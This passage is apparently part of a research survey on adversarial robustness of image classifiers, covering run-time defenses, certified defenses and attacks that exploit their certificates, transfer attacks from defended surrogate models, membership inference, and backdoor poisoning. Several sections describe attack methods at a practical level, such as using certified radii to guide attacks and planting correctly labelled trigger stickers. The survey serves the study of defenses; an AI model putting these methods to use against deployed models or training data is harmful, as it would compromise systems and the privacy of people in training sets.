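AID-purifier uses a second network, trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and changes each image until that network classifies it as clean. HD changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that this disturbs wrong answers more than right ones. SODEF adds a layer designed to draw slightly different inputs towards the same stable state. Contrastive purification changes the image to restore regularities that natural images share.

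The original evaluations of these defenses relied largely on adversarial examples made against the plain network and then passed to the defended one. Some used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks that by default returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the network already misclassifies the image. Because the plain networks were fairly robust, many of the images passed on were unaltered. With such a test, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for SODEF, seven points above the plain network. When they instead passed on strongly altered versions of every image, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

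An extra step that changes images can cause errors on harmless ones. Croce and colleagues point out that HD can make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, most easily when the image is near the boundary between two classes. An attack that fails against the plain network may leave the image near that boundary, and the defense may then push it across. The purifiers could fail in the same way, and they also give an attacker another network to exploit.

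### How certain the losses are

Croce and colleagues ran most of these tests on 1,000 images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 18.2%. The other three losses in the table are 1.0 to 2.0 points, less than one standard error of the difference.

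That calculation is probably too strict, since both versions of a network were tested on the same images. The comparison should instead use the number of images that each version got right and the other got wrong. Even a one-point loss would be convincing if the defense added ten errors and fixed none, but not if it added 60 and fixed 50, although the total scores would be the same. HD's result comes with a margin of 0.14 points, but this reflects the defense's randomness over repeated runs, not the choice of images.

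The plain and defended networks also faced different attacks. For AID-purifier, Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the plain network and a gradient attack adapted to the defense on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner's test of defensive distillation had a similar mismatch, but this one may well favour the defense. AutoAttack is a strong test of ordinary networks, so the plain network's true accuracy under attack is unlikely to be much lower than measured. Run-time defenses are harder to attack, partly because their gradients are difficult to compute, and a better attack could lower their scores further. The retest of contrastive purification may also have weakened the defense by processing images in batches of 50 instead of 512.

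The harm also depended on the underlying network. HD lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained network by two percentage points but barely affected two others: one stayed at 59.2% and the other went from 45.0% to 45.2%. On images of house numbers, AID-purifier raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. That underlying network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training without any run-time defense.

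The remaining four defenses all improved robustness, but the networks they started from had little or none, so the tests could hardly have revealed harm. Three raised it from 0% to 3.7%, 5.6% (for a smaller limit of 2/255) and 33.7%, and the fourth raised it from 7.7% to 12.6%. The designers had reported between about 50% and 69.7%, and one team had argued that an adaptive attack on its defense was infeasible. The nine defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as the plain network to classify an image.

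### How certificates can help an attacker

A certified defense's proof, if valid, covers every attack method, but an attacker can still use the certificate as information about the model.

Randomized smoothing, one of the most widely used methods of certification, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top answer gets a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_2$, then no L2 change smaller than

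$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is about 0.64. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of the shares, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used these radii to guide an attack. A certificate rules out a region around the image, so the attacker doesn't need to search there. Once the attacker finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, that wrong answer often has a certificate too, and its radius shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original image without losing the error. The resulting changes were up to 55% smaller than those of the next best method, and smaller changes are harder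 to detect.

The largest reductions came on ImageNet, where the two attacks' success rates also differed most. At the lower of two noise levels, the median size of the change was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images and the older one on 82%. The medians count only successes, so the new attack's median may leave out the hardest images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the two attacks succeeded about equally often, the reduction was between 7% and 15%. Cullen and colleagues also compared sizes image by image. On ImageNet at the lower noise level, their attack found the smallest change for 84% of the images it attacked successfully.

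All of these tests attacked certified models. They show that a certified model is easier to attack when its certificates are available, but not that it is easier to attack than an uncertified one. Certification could make the changes needed for a successful attack much larger, and access to the certificates might then undo only part of that increase.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, since anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate it, so they would release only the predicted class. Honest users would then lose the certificate too, although a developer could still use it internally.

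### Strong certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made adversarial examples that also received certificates. They allowed changes larger than the certified radius but kept them smooth and close to neutral in colour, so the altered images still looked natural. They searched for changes that made the model give the same wrong label to nearly all noisy copies of an image, which produces a large certified radius. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier classified a black swan as a hook.

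On CIFAR-10, the model's wrong answers on attacked images had larger radii on average than its correct answers on natural images. With noise of 0.5, the mean radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The attack was less successful on ImageNet. The radii were almost equal at the lowest noise level, and attacked images had clearly smaller ones at the two higher levels, for example 0.38 compared with 0.61. To save computation, the ImageNet attack targeted only ten of the possible wrong classes, so a fuller search might do better.

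They also attacked networks certified by a different method, which tracks the largest effect that bounded noise could have in each layer. For the smaller networks certified at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, about 28% of natural images received a correct label with a certificate, while about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate. Users therefore could not rely on a certificate as a sign that the label was correct.

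These certificates were all correct. Each guaranteed that small changes to the submitted image would not alter the model's answer, and the attacker had already moved that image far from the original. An undefended network would probably misclassify many such images too. The new danger comes from how the surrounding system uses the certificates, for instance if it lets certified images skip a human check. The certified models that ignored meaningful changes to digits had a different problem, because they kept their old answer after the correct one had changed.

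Rounding can also make certificates false. The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) presents a deliberately constructed classifier that the standard method certified as correct on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images within an L2 radius of 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The paper also gives a correction that avoids this weakness with almost no extra computation for image classifiers.

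### The dispute over what certification is worth

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certification may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a distance to the nearest image with a different answer, and can do so whether the current answer is right or wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would always be certified. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to drop other protections, and that published certificates will help attackers, as their earlier experiments showed.

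They also point out that a guarantee in one distance measure may provide little protection in another. For an image with $d$ values, an L2 radius of $r$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.009, or a little over 2/255. The usual limit for L-infinity attacks on that dataset is 8/255.

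Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which predates the position paper and so isn't a reply to it. They acknowledge that real attackers need not limit the L2 or L-infinity size of their changes, and that few practitioners use certified defenses. But they regard resistance to such small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, because a model that fails against faint noise is unlikely to be safe against a less restricted attacker. They also argue that certification ends the cycle of defenses and adaptive attacks within the stated limit, since no attack can find an adversarial example where none exists. They see no unavoidable conflict in theory between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification, provided that examples of different classes lie far enough apart.

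Mangal and colleagues describe a use of certificates that partly answers the later criticism. A model can check each image and withhold its answer unless the certified radius is at least, say, 0.5. If an attacker changed an accepted image by less than 0.5, the model would have given the same answer for the original. The certificate still can't show whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker whose limit is known. Ghiasi and colleagues' altered images passed such checks because their changes were larger than the limit, so the disagreement is about whether a developer can count on attackers to stay within it.

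## Defended models as a source of attacks on other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them against another, the target. The attacker doesn't need trial queries to the target, so limiting queries doesn't stop the attack. The surrogate can be a defended model, so a defense may affect both the people who adopt it and people whose models are attacked using someone else's defended model.

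### Why a defended model can make a good surrogate

Suppose the attacker moves an image a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The target's loss then rises by roughly

$$\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{target}} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Adversarial training can push this product both ways. It makes the target's loss less steep, which protects the target. But if it also makes defended models rely on the same features, their gradients point in more similar directions, and an attack on one works better on another. The formula doesn't say which effect is larger.

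Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, showed that a little adversarial training makes a network a much better surrogate for attacking other models. They built adversarial examples on ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the L2 limit used in training. Each example was one of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with L-infinity changes of up to 16/255. An attack succeeded only if the target classified the image as one particular wrong class. The targets here are VGG16 (a convolutional network), a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP, all undefended.

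| L2 limit in the surrogate's training | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues think that ordinary networks each depend on somewhat different fragile features, while a slightly robust network depends on features that all of them use. To test this, they altered images until the surrogate's representation of each one resembled its representation of a quite different picture, then checked whether the target's representation had also moved toward its representation of that picture. For one target, EfficientNet-B4, the similarity between the two (where 1 means identical direction) was 0.085 with an undefended surrogate, 0.237 with a training limit of 0.1, and 0.074 with a limit of 5. The similarity presumably fell at the higher limit because a very robust network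 ignores many features that ordinary networks use.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, give a compatible explanation based on gradients. Adversarial training smooths the surrogate's loss, so an attack direction stays useful over a longer distance, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of undefended models. Most of the smoothing occurs when the perturbation limit used in training is small, while the similarity keeps falling as the limit grows.

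Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on undefended networks hardly transferred to defended targets. Success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust, with no such early peak.

### Thirty-six architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared all four combinations of defended and undefended surrogates and targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in a defended and an undefended version. They built the adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Their attack method adds up gradients over 20 copies of each image, from nearly black to full brightness, to find the pixels that most affect the surrogate's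 prediction.

| Accuracy of targets | Unaltered images | Examples from undefended surrogates | Examples from defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended targets | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Defended targets | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

The defense raised the target model's accuracy by 15 points against attackers with ordinary surrogate models but lowered it by 13 points against attackers with defended ones. Defended targets were less accurate than undefended targets in 30 of the 32 pairings with a defended surrogate. If attackers couldn't choose their surrogates, the defense would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about 53% of attacks came from defended models. Attackers who could choose would use a defended surrogate whether or not the target was defended, and defended targets would then have half the accuracy of undefended ones.

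Awad and colleagues attribute this transfer to shared features. In their maps of which pixels influenced each model, a defended network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the undefended version responded more to feather texture and background. Defended models that rely on the same parts of an object would have the same weaknesses. However, the maps are illustrations and don't measure how much of the transfer shared features explain.

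### A lower starting point and a large attack

The defended targets were already 14 points less accurate than the undefended targets on unaltered images. Under attack from defended surrogates, they lost 51.2 points and the undefended targets lost 51.7, so the gap hardly changed and the defense added no vulnerability as measured in points.

The result is different when measured as a proportion of the images each model had classified correctly before the attack. The defended targets still classified about 20% of those images correctly, compared with about 34% for the undefended targets, assuming that the attack rarely corrects a mistake. The proportion seems the better measure because an attacker can only take away answers that were already right. The images that only the undefended models got right were probably harder and should be easy to attack, so a comparison restricted to images both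 got right might show an even wider gap. Clean accuracy explains part of the result but probably not all of it.

The attack was also far larger than those the models were trained to resist. Awad and colleagues trained their models with a limit of 2/255, one eighth of the attack's 16/255. Direct attacks of only 5/255 cut the eight defended targets' accuracy to between 6% and 13%. The result at 16/255 therefore doesn't contradict any robustness claim, although real attackers need not stay within the training limit.

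Some of the attacked images may also have looked like something else to people, but Awad and colleagues didn't ask people to relabel them. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 permits an L2 change of up to about 24. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, changes not much larger than that, calculated on a defended network, usually altered what people saw. The two attacks differ in more than size, so the comparison only suggests a possible problem, mainly for examples from defended surrogates.

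The two groups of target models differed in more than the defense. The undefended models came pretrained from a public library, while Awad and colleagues trained all the defended ones themselves, using much the same recipe within each family of architectures. The shared recipe could have made the defended models unusually similar to one another.

### The same question with 181 models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attack methods on 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Their defended models came from many research groups, and they used the attack limits of a standard robustness benchmark, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They report how much each attack reduced accuracy, separately from the errors that models made without any attack. The next table gives the average reduction in percentage points when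 the surrogate was a defended model of medium robustness.

| Accuracy lost | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended targets | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended targets | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended targets | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended targets | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Defended models lost more accuracy to attacks from defended surrogates than from undefended ones, as in Awad and colleagues' experiment, but they still lost less than undefended models facing the same defended surrogates. Part of that advantage comes from one attack method, LGV, which retrains the surrogate first and may undo its defense. Without LGV, the losses on ImageNet would be nearly equal, at about 5.3 points for undefended targets and 4.4 for defended ones. When AutoAttack was run on the defended CIFAR-10 surrogate, defended targets lost more than undefended ones (12.8 points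 versus 10.6).

One of the strongest attacks on ImageNet, when run with the defended surrogate, added 8.1 percentage points of error to defended targets and 10.6 to undefended ones. The defended targets still ended with a higher error rate, 36.4% compared with 34.8%, because their error rate on unaltered images was already higher. Comparing only the final error rates therefore makes the defense look slightly harmful.

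These results favour the defense by a wide margin when an attacker can choose both the method and the surrogate. The most damaging combination produced an average error rate of 71% on undefended ImageNet models and about 36% on defended ones. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 98% and 29%.

### Separating damage from shared weaknesses

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether defended models share directions of attack or whether large changes simply damage any image. Their main test limited changes to 4/255 and used 500 images that all the models classified correctly before the attack, so the models started with equal accuracy. They used plain projected gradient descent so that clever attack design couldn't explain the transfer between models.

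They also compared the models' gradients directly. For each image, they marked every pixel value by whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower it, or have almost no effect. The maps had almost nothing in common between undefended models, or between a defended and an undefended model, but they overlapped among defended models of different architectures. This overlap supports the idea that defended models share weaknesses.

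The weaknesses were not very useful to an attacker at this size. Across four defended ImageNet classifiers, examples built on one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues put more weight on a normalised rate, which is the transfer success rate divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Examples from a defended Swin-B, a kind of vision transformer, fooled a defended ResNet-50 7.0% of the time, and a direct attack did so 32.2% of the time, so the normalised rate is 22%. This rate measures how well an attack transfers relative to a direct attack, but it doesn't measure how exposed the target is, since a robust target gets a higher rate just because direct attacks on it often fail.

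Their results at 16/255 can be compared more closely with those of Awad and colleagues, who used the same limit. All of the following examples come from the same defended Swin-B.

| Share of images misclassified | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 68.0% | 19.8% |
| ViT-B | 71.4% | 54.6% |

Here the defense helped every target, the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found at the same limit. The comparison rests on one surrogate and a simpler attack method, but it shows that their result isn't a general property of large attacks from defended models. Wang and colleagues distrust the 16/255 setting because a change that large may disrupt any model. But size alone can't be the cause, because examples of the same size built on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same method fooled other undefended models only 6.2% of the time.

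### Where the defense did make things worse

Wang and colleagues found a pattern closer to Awad and colleagues' in LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They compared four versions that differed only in their image encoder. One used the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the other three used encoders adversarially trained by different methods. At 4/255, examples built on one defended encoder made the undefended system answer wrongly on 0.8% to 2.4% of questions, and the other defended systems on 6.0% to 11.8%. Adopting a defended encoder therefore increased the risk from this attack, and clean accuracy can't explain the difference because every system had answered these questions correctly before the attack.

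The risk was still small, and at 16/255 the difference nearly disappeared, with average error rates of about 30% for the undefended system and 31% for the defended ones. The surrogate and target also shared the same language model and connecting layer, which gave the attacker more knowledge than usual. The defense was worthwhile for a system built on a public encoder, because an attacker who used the ordinary CLIP encoder as the surrogate could fool the undefended system 35.0% of the time at 4/255, while even direct attacks on the defended systems succeeded at most 13.8% of the time.

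Purifiers, which clean an image before classification, gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them in front of the same undefended ResNet-50, using attack images generated through a ninth. Without a purifier, the ResNet-50 misclassified 87.6% of these images. Five purifiers lowered that figure, the best of them to 58.0%, but three raised it. The rate rose to 91.2% with SSNI, which adjusts its noise to each image, to 94.2% with a simple averaging filter, and to 96.2% with a Gaussian blur.

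These three purifiers also caused errors on unaltered images, and the blur caused errors on 11% of them. As with the classifiers, the conclusion depends on how these errors are taken into account. If they are subtracted, the attack added slightly fewer errors with the blur than without it. But of the images classified correctly before the attack, only about 4% were still classified correctly afterward with the blur, compared with 12% without it. The blur still helped a lot against attackers who ignored purification. Examples built directly on the classifier always fooled it, but they fooled the blurred version only 32.8% of the time.

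The studies may disagree because some used more similar defended models than others. Awad and colleagues trained their targets and surrogates with closely related recipes, and the three defended encoders in the LLaVA experiment are all variants of CLIP's. The defended classifiers that helped their owners came from a wider range of research projects. In the formula above, a shared recipe would increase $\cos\theta$ without making the target's loss less steep. This explanation is a conjecture, since none of these studies varies the similarity of the recipes while keeping everything else fixed.

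### Other people's models, and what publication changes

Defending one model can also harm the owners of undefended models by giving attackers a better surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that switching from undefended to defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of the same undefended targets under attack from 32.9% to 26.6%.

This second kind of harm depends on the size of the attack and on how strongly the surrogate's developers trained it. Fenaux and colleagues, who used smaller attacks, found ordinary surrogates far more effective against undefended models than defended ones were. *RobustBench* (2020), the benchmark that supplied their defended models, found that transfer on CIFAR-10 was weakest from defended to undefended networks. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a small subset of ImageNet, adversarial training of the surrogate raised the success rate against an undefended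 VGG16 only from 11.2% to 14.7% at an attack size of 4/255, but from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255.

A defended model gives attackers a new surrogate only if its parameters are public. Publication also spares attackers the computation needed to train a surrogate themselves. *RobustBench* offers defended models that anyone can load with two lines of code, and Springer and colleagues used published models because training several robust ImageNet networks would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that attackers could use their technique on existing systems.

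Withholding defended models would not stop attackers who can train their own networks, because they can make better surrogates. Zhang and colleagues combined two training methods that smooth a network without using adversarial examples. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, adversarial examples made with the resulting surrogate fooled an undefended VGG16 76.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an adversarially trained surrogate and 28.7% for an ordinary one.

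Publication poses a different risk to other defended models. Wang and colleagues point out that a private system may use a published defense strategy, which lets attackers practise on a public model of the same kind. If the public model has the same parameters as the one a company deploys, attackers can attack those parameters directly and don't need transfer. Just announcing that a model is defended seems to matter much less. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a model loses from such an announcement under each of their attacks. The loss was at most about one percentage point, and there was often none.

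Defended models also have practical benefits. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that defended networks matched or beat ordinary ones as starting points for 12 other classification tasks and for detecting and outlining objects. Researchers also need public defended models to measure transfer attacks properly. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed attackers to use defended surrogates, the largest accuracy loss that any attack caused in defended CIFAR-10 models rose from 4.6 to 17.2 points. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still compares ensemble attacks using examples built on four ordinary networks, so the defended targets in that comparison may look safer than they are.

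## Attacks on privacy, training data and model ownership

The attackers discussed so far alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Others try to find out whose records are in the training data, plant a hidden flaw during training, or copy the model. Adversarial training affects these attacks too. It usually makes it easier to find out whose records are in the training data, and it can make a planted flaw far more effective or almost harmless, depending on how the attacker plants it.

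### Finding out who is in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, knowing that a person's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there. In the simplest attack, the attacker submits the record and guesses "member" if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold, since models tend to be more confident about data they were trained on.

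*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested this on models with six defenses. Three are forms of adversarial training: the standard method, a "distributional" version that penalizes large changes instead of capping them, and a "difference-based" version that penalizes any difference between the model's outputs for the original and altered images. The other three are certified defenses, which compute an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change could cause and train the model to lower that limit.

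Song and colleagues also designed two attacks for defended models. One makes an adversarial example from the record and checks the model's confidence on that example instead of the record. The other uses the worst-case confidence that a certified defense computes. The table gives the best result of these attacks on each model. Half of the records tested were members, so random guessing would score 50%. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

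| Share of correct guesses about membership | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Certified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Certified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | – |
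| Certified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | – |

Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the margin over random guessing. On Yale Face, the advantage was 11.7% against the undefended model and 52.1% against the one certified with interval bounds, about 4.5 times as much. All three forms of adversarial training increased the risk on every dataset. The certified defenses increased it on Yale Face, but on Fashion-MNIST they reduced the attack's success almost to that of random guessing.

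With these scores, an attacker could reliably identify few members if members were rare. Suppose one in a hundred candidate records is a member, and the attacker is equally accurate on members and non-members. At the CIFAR-10 rates, about 3% of the records the attacker flags would be members if the model had standard adversarial training, compared with 1.3% if it did not. But some records are much more exposed than average. With a stronger attack trained separately for each class, Song and colleagues guessed membership correctly 90.6% of the time for one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

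### Why a defended model reveals more

Ordinary training fits the model to each training image, while adversarial training fits it to a neighbourhood of altered versions around each one. The model may learn to resist changes to those images much better than changes to new ones. On CIFAR-10, the standard adversarially trained model kept 96.1% accuracy on attacked training images but only 46.6% on attacked test images. An attacker could adversarially alter each record and guess "member" if the model still classified it correctly, and "non-member" otherwise. That would be right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, or 74.7% overall, so this gap alone accounts for nearly all of the 75.7% in the table.

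The same trick is useless against the undefended model, which gets every attacked image wrong whether or not it was in the training set.

Individual training records also affect a defended model more. Song and colleagues removed ten training images at a time, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence on the removed images changed. Across 60 images, confidence changed more for the adversarially trained model than for the undefended one.

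Even a mild defense made the model leak more information. With a training limit of 2/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.0% to 93.7%, but the attacker's success rose from 57.4% to 66.5%, and it reached 72.4% at 4/255. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have seen little change at 2/255 and missed the effect on privacy.

Fitting the neighbourhood around each training image takes much more capacity, roughly the ability to fit complicated patterns, than fitting the images alone. A network too small to fit the neighbourhoods therefore reveals less about which images it was trained on. When Song and colleagues widened an adversarially trained network, it resisted adversarial perturbations of its training images better but also revealed more about which images were in the training set.

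This probably explains the low scores for certified defenses on Fashion-MNIST. Those models correctly classified fewer than 90% of their unaltered training images, so they performed similarly on seen and unseen images. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by training a certified CIFAR-10 model on a fifth of the data, a small enough set for it to fit. The attacker's success rate rose from 71.5% without the defense to 78.5% with a training limit of 0.75/255. At a limit of 1.5/255, the model fit the data less well and the rate fell to 72.7%. The privacy gain on Fashion-MNIST was therefore a side effect of poor training, which developers would normally try to fix.

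### Backdoors that get stronger

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. A backdoor is a flaw planted this way that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a model might read road signs correctly except when a sign carries a certain sticker. Developers who collect images from the web can pick up poisoned ones without knowing it. Accuracy on clean test images doesn't reveal the backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger.

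Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker in the corner of some training images, at a poisoning rate of 5%. All of these images came from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose later, so a person checking their labels would find them correct. They trained one network normally and another of the same design on L-infinity adversarial examples. They measured backdoor success as the share of test images with the sticker that the network wrongly assigned to the attacker's class.

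| | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The defense clearly did harm here, since the poisoned data were the same for both networks and the loss of clean accuracy is far too small to explain the increases. The defense also let the attacker succeed with less poisoned data. With 1% of the data poisoned, backdoor success on CIFAR-10 was 15.2% without adversarial training and 88.9% with it. Certified training with interval bounds had a similar effect on MNIST, raising backdoor success from 36.3% to 92.4%.

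Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that each network uses. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that noise can erase. A sticker that appears only with one label is a strong, reliable clue, like the single strong feature in the data that Tsipras and colleagues invented, so a robust network learns to use it. In their summary, the reviewers at NeurIPS (2020), where the paper was published, describe the finding more narrowly, as robust models picking up correctly labelled triggers more readily. They question whether it is best described as a general tradeoff between two kinds of robustness.

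Some of Weng and colleagues' own results support that caution, since they show that robustness to adversarial examples and vulnerability to backdoors can each occur without the other. On MNIST, adversarial training combined with layers that filter noise inside the network gave 90.6% accuracy under attack, while the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time, little more than on the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the same layers without adversarial training raised backdoor success to 99.6% and gave no resistance to adversarial examples.

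The harm also depends on whether the attacker can mislabel images. An attacker who can has little to gain from adversarial training, since putting a sticker on mislabelled images already worked 98.1% of the time against a normally trained ImageNet network. Adversarial training matters most when the attacker has to keep the labels correct to avoid being noticed.

### Backdoors that nearly disappear

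Manoj and Blum (2021) got the opposite result on MNIST in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. They chose a target digit, such as 0, added the trigger to images of other digits, and labelled those images as the target. With between 5% and 30% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 100% of the time on a normally trained network, but only 0% to 5% of the time on one trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

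Manoj and Blum studied a model's spare capacity to memorise wrong labels for unusual inputs without making mistakes on ordinary ones. They proved that some such capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor attack in their setting. In a linear classifier, this capacity comes from directions in which natural data do not vary. The attacker puts the trigger in one of these directions and trains the classifier to respond to it. Tanay and colleagues used the same directions to make a classifier fragile without changing its test results.

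Adversarial training removes the spare capacity if the trigger is within the training limit. The network must classify every clean 3 as "3" under all permitted changes, including the addition of the X, but the poisoned data label a 3 with an X as "0". No network can do both, and the clean images outnumber the poisoned ones. Consistent with this, when 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data were poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of its training labels wrong, so it seems to have left most of the false labels unlearned. The normally trained network got about 1% wrong in every case. Developers can therefore treat an unexpectedly high training error as a sign of tampering with the data.

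This conflict doesn't arise in Weng and colleagues' experiment, because their poisoned images had correct labels, so a network could resist noise and use the sticker at the same time. A visible sticker also changes a few pixels by far more than the 8/255 allowed in training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so those networks weren't trained to ignore it. Because the two studies differ in both the labels and the size of the trigger, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

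### Matching the training to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the type of perturbation used in adversarial training and found that it works against triggers that the perturbations disrupt. On CIFAR-10, training on L-infinity noise of up to 4/255 cut the success rate of a faint cartoon picture blended over the whole image from 98.5% to 4.6%. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels did little against that trigger, but it cut the success rate of a small checkerboard sticker from 100% to 3.0%. Moving the pixels breaks up the sticker, so the network can't learn to rely on its exact shape.

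The size of the perturbations used in training also mattered. With L-infinity training, the sticker's success rate rose with the perturbation limit, reaching 100% at 12/255, then fell almost to zero at 16/255. Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete for this reason. That is a fair criticism of the general claim, but in practice the usual limit of 8/255 lies in the range where the defense strengthened the backdoor, and at 16/255 clean accuracy was only about 70%. In the 2023 journal version of Gao and colleagues' study, training on displaced pixels stopped the sticker while keeping clean accuracy at about 85%.

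A developer usually doesn't know what trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. One of the defenses they compared it with repairs the model after training and left attack success at 7.8% and clean accuracy at 88.2%. That defense needs a set of clean data, which the combined training doesn't.

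Adversarial training may also make an existing backdoor easier to remove. Weng and colleagues used a method that works out the likely trigger from the trained network and then retrains the network to ignore it. For a complicated trigger on ImageNet, the backdoor's success rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% on a normally trained network and from 49.7% to 4.0% on an adversarially trained one. This is weaker evidence than their main experiment, in which only the defense changed. Here the starting rates also differed, and the normally trained network had learned its backdoor from mislabelled images while the other had learned from correctly labelled ones.

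### Poisoning aimed at adversarial training

Some attackers may want to spoil the defense itself. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* by making training images easier to classify. They trained a slightly robust helper network, then changed every image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss.

Their explanation uses data adapted from the invented data of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each weak feature has an average of 0.02 in the direction of the correct label, and both the poisoner and the later attacker may change it by 0.04:

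1. The poisoner raises the average in the training data to 0.06.
2. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.04 reduces it to 0.02. The feature still points to the correct label, so the classifier keeps using it.
3. In unpoisoned test data the average is 0.02, and an attack of 0.04 turns it into −0.02, which points to the wrong label.

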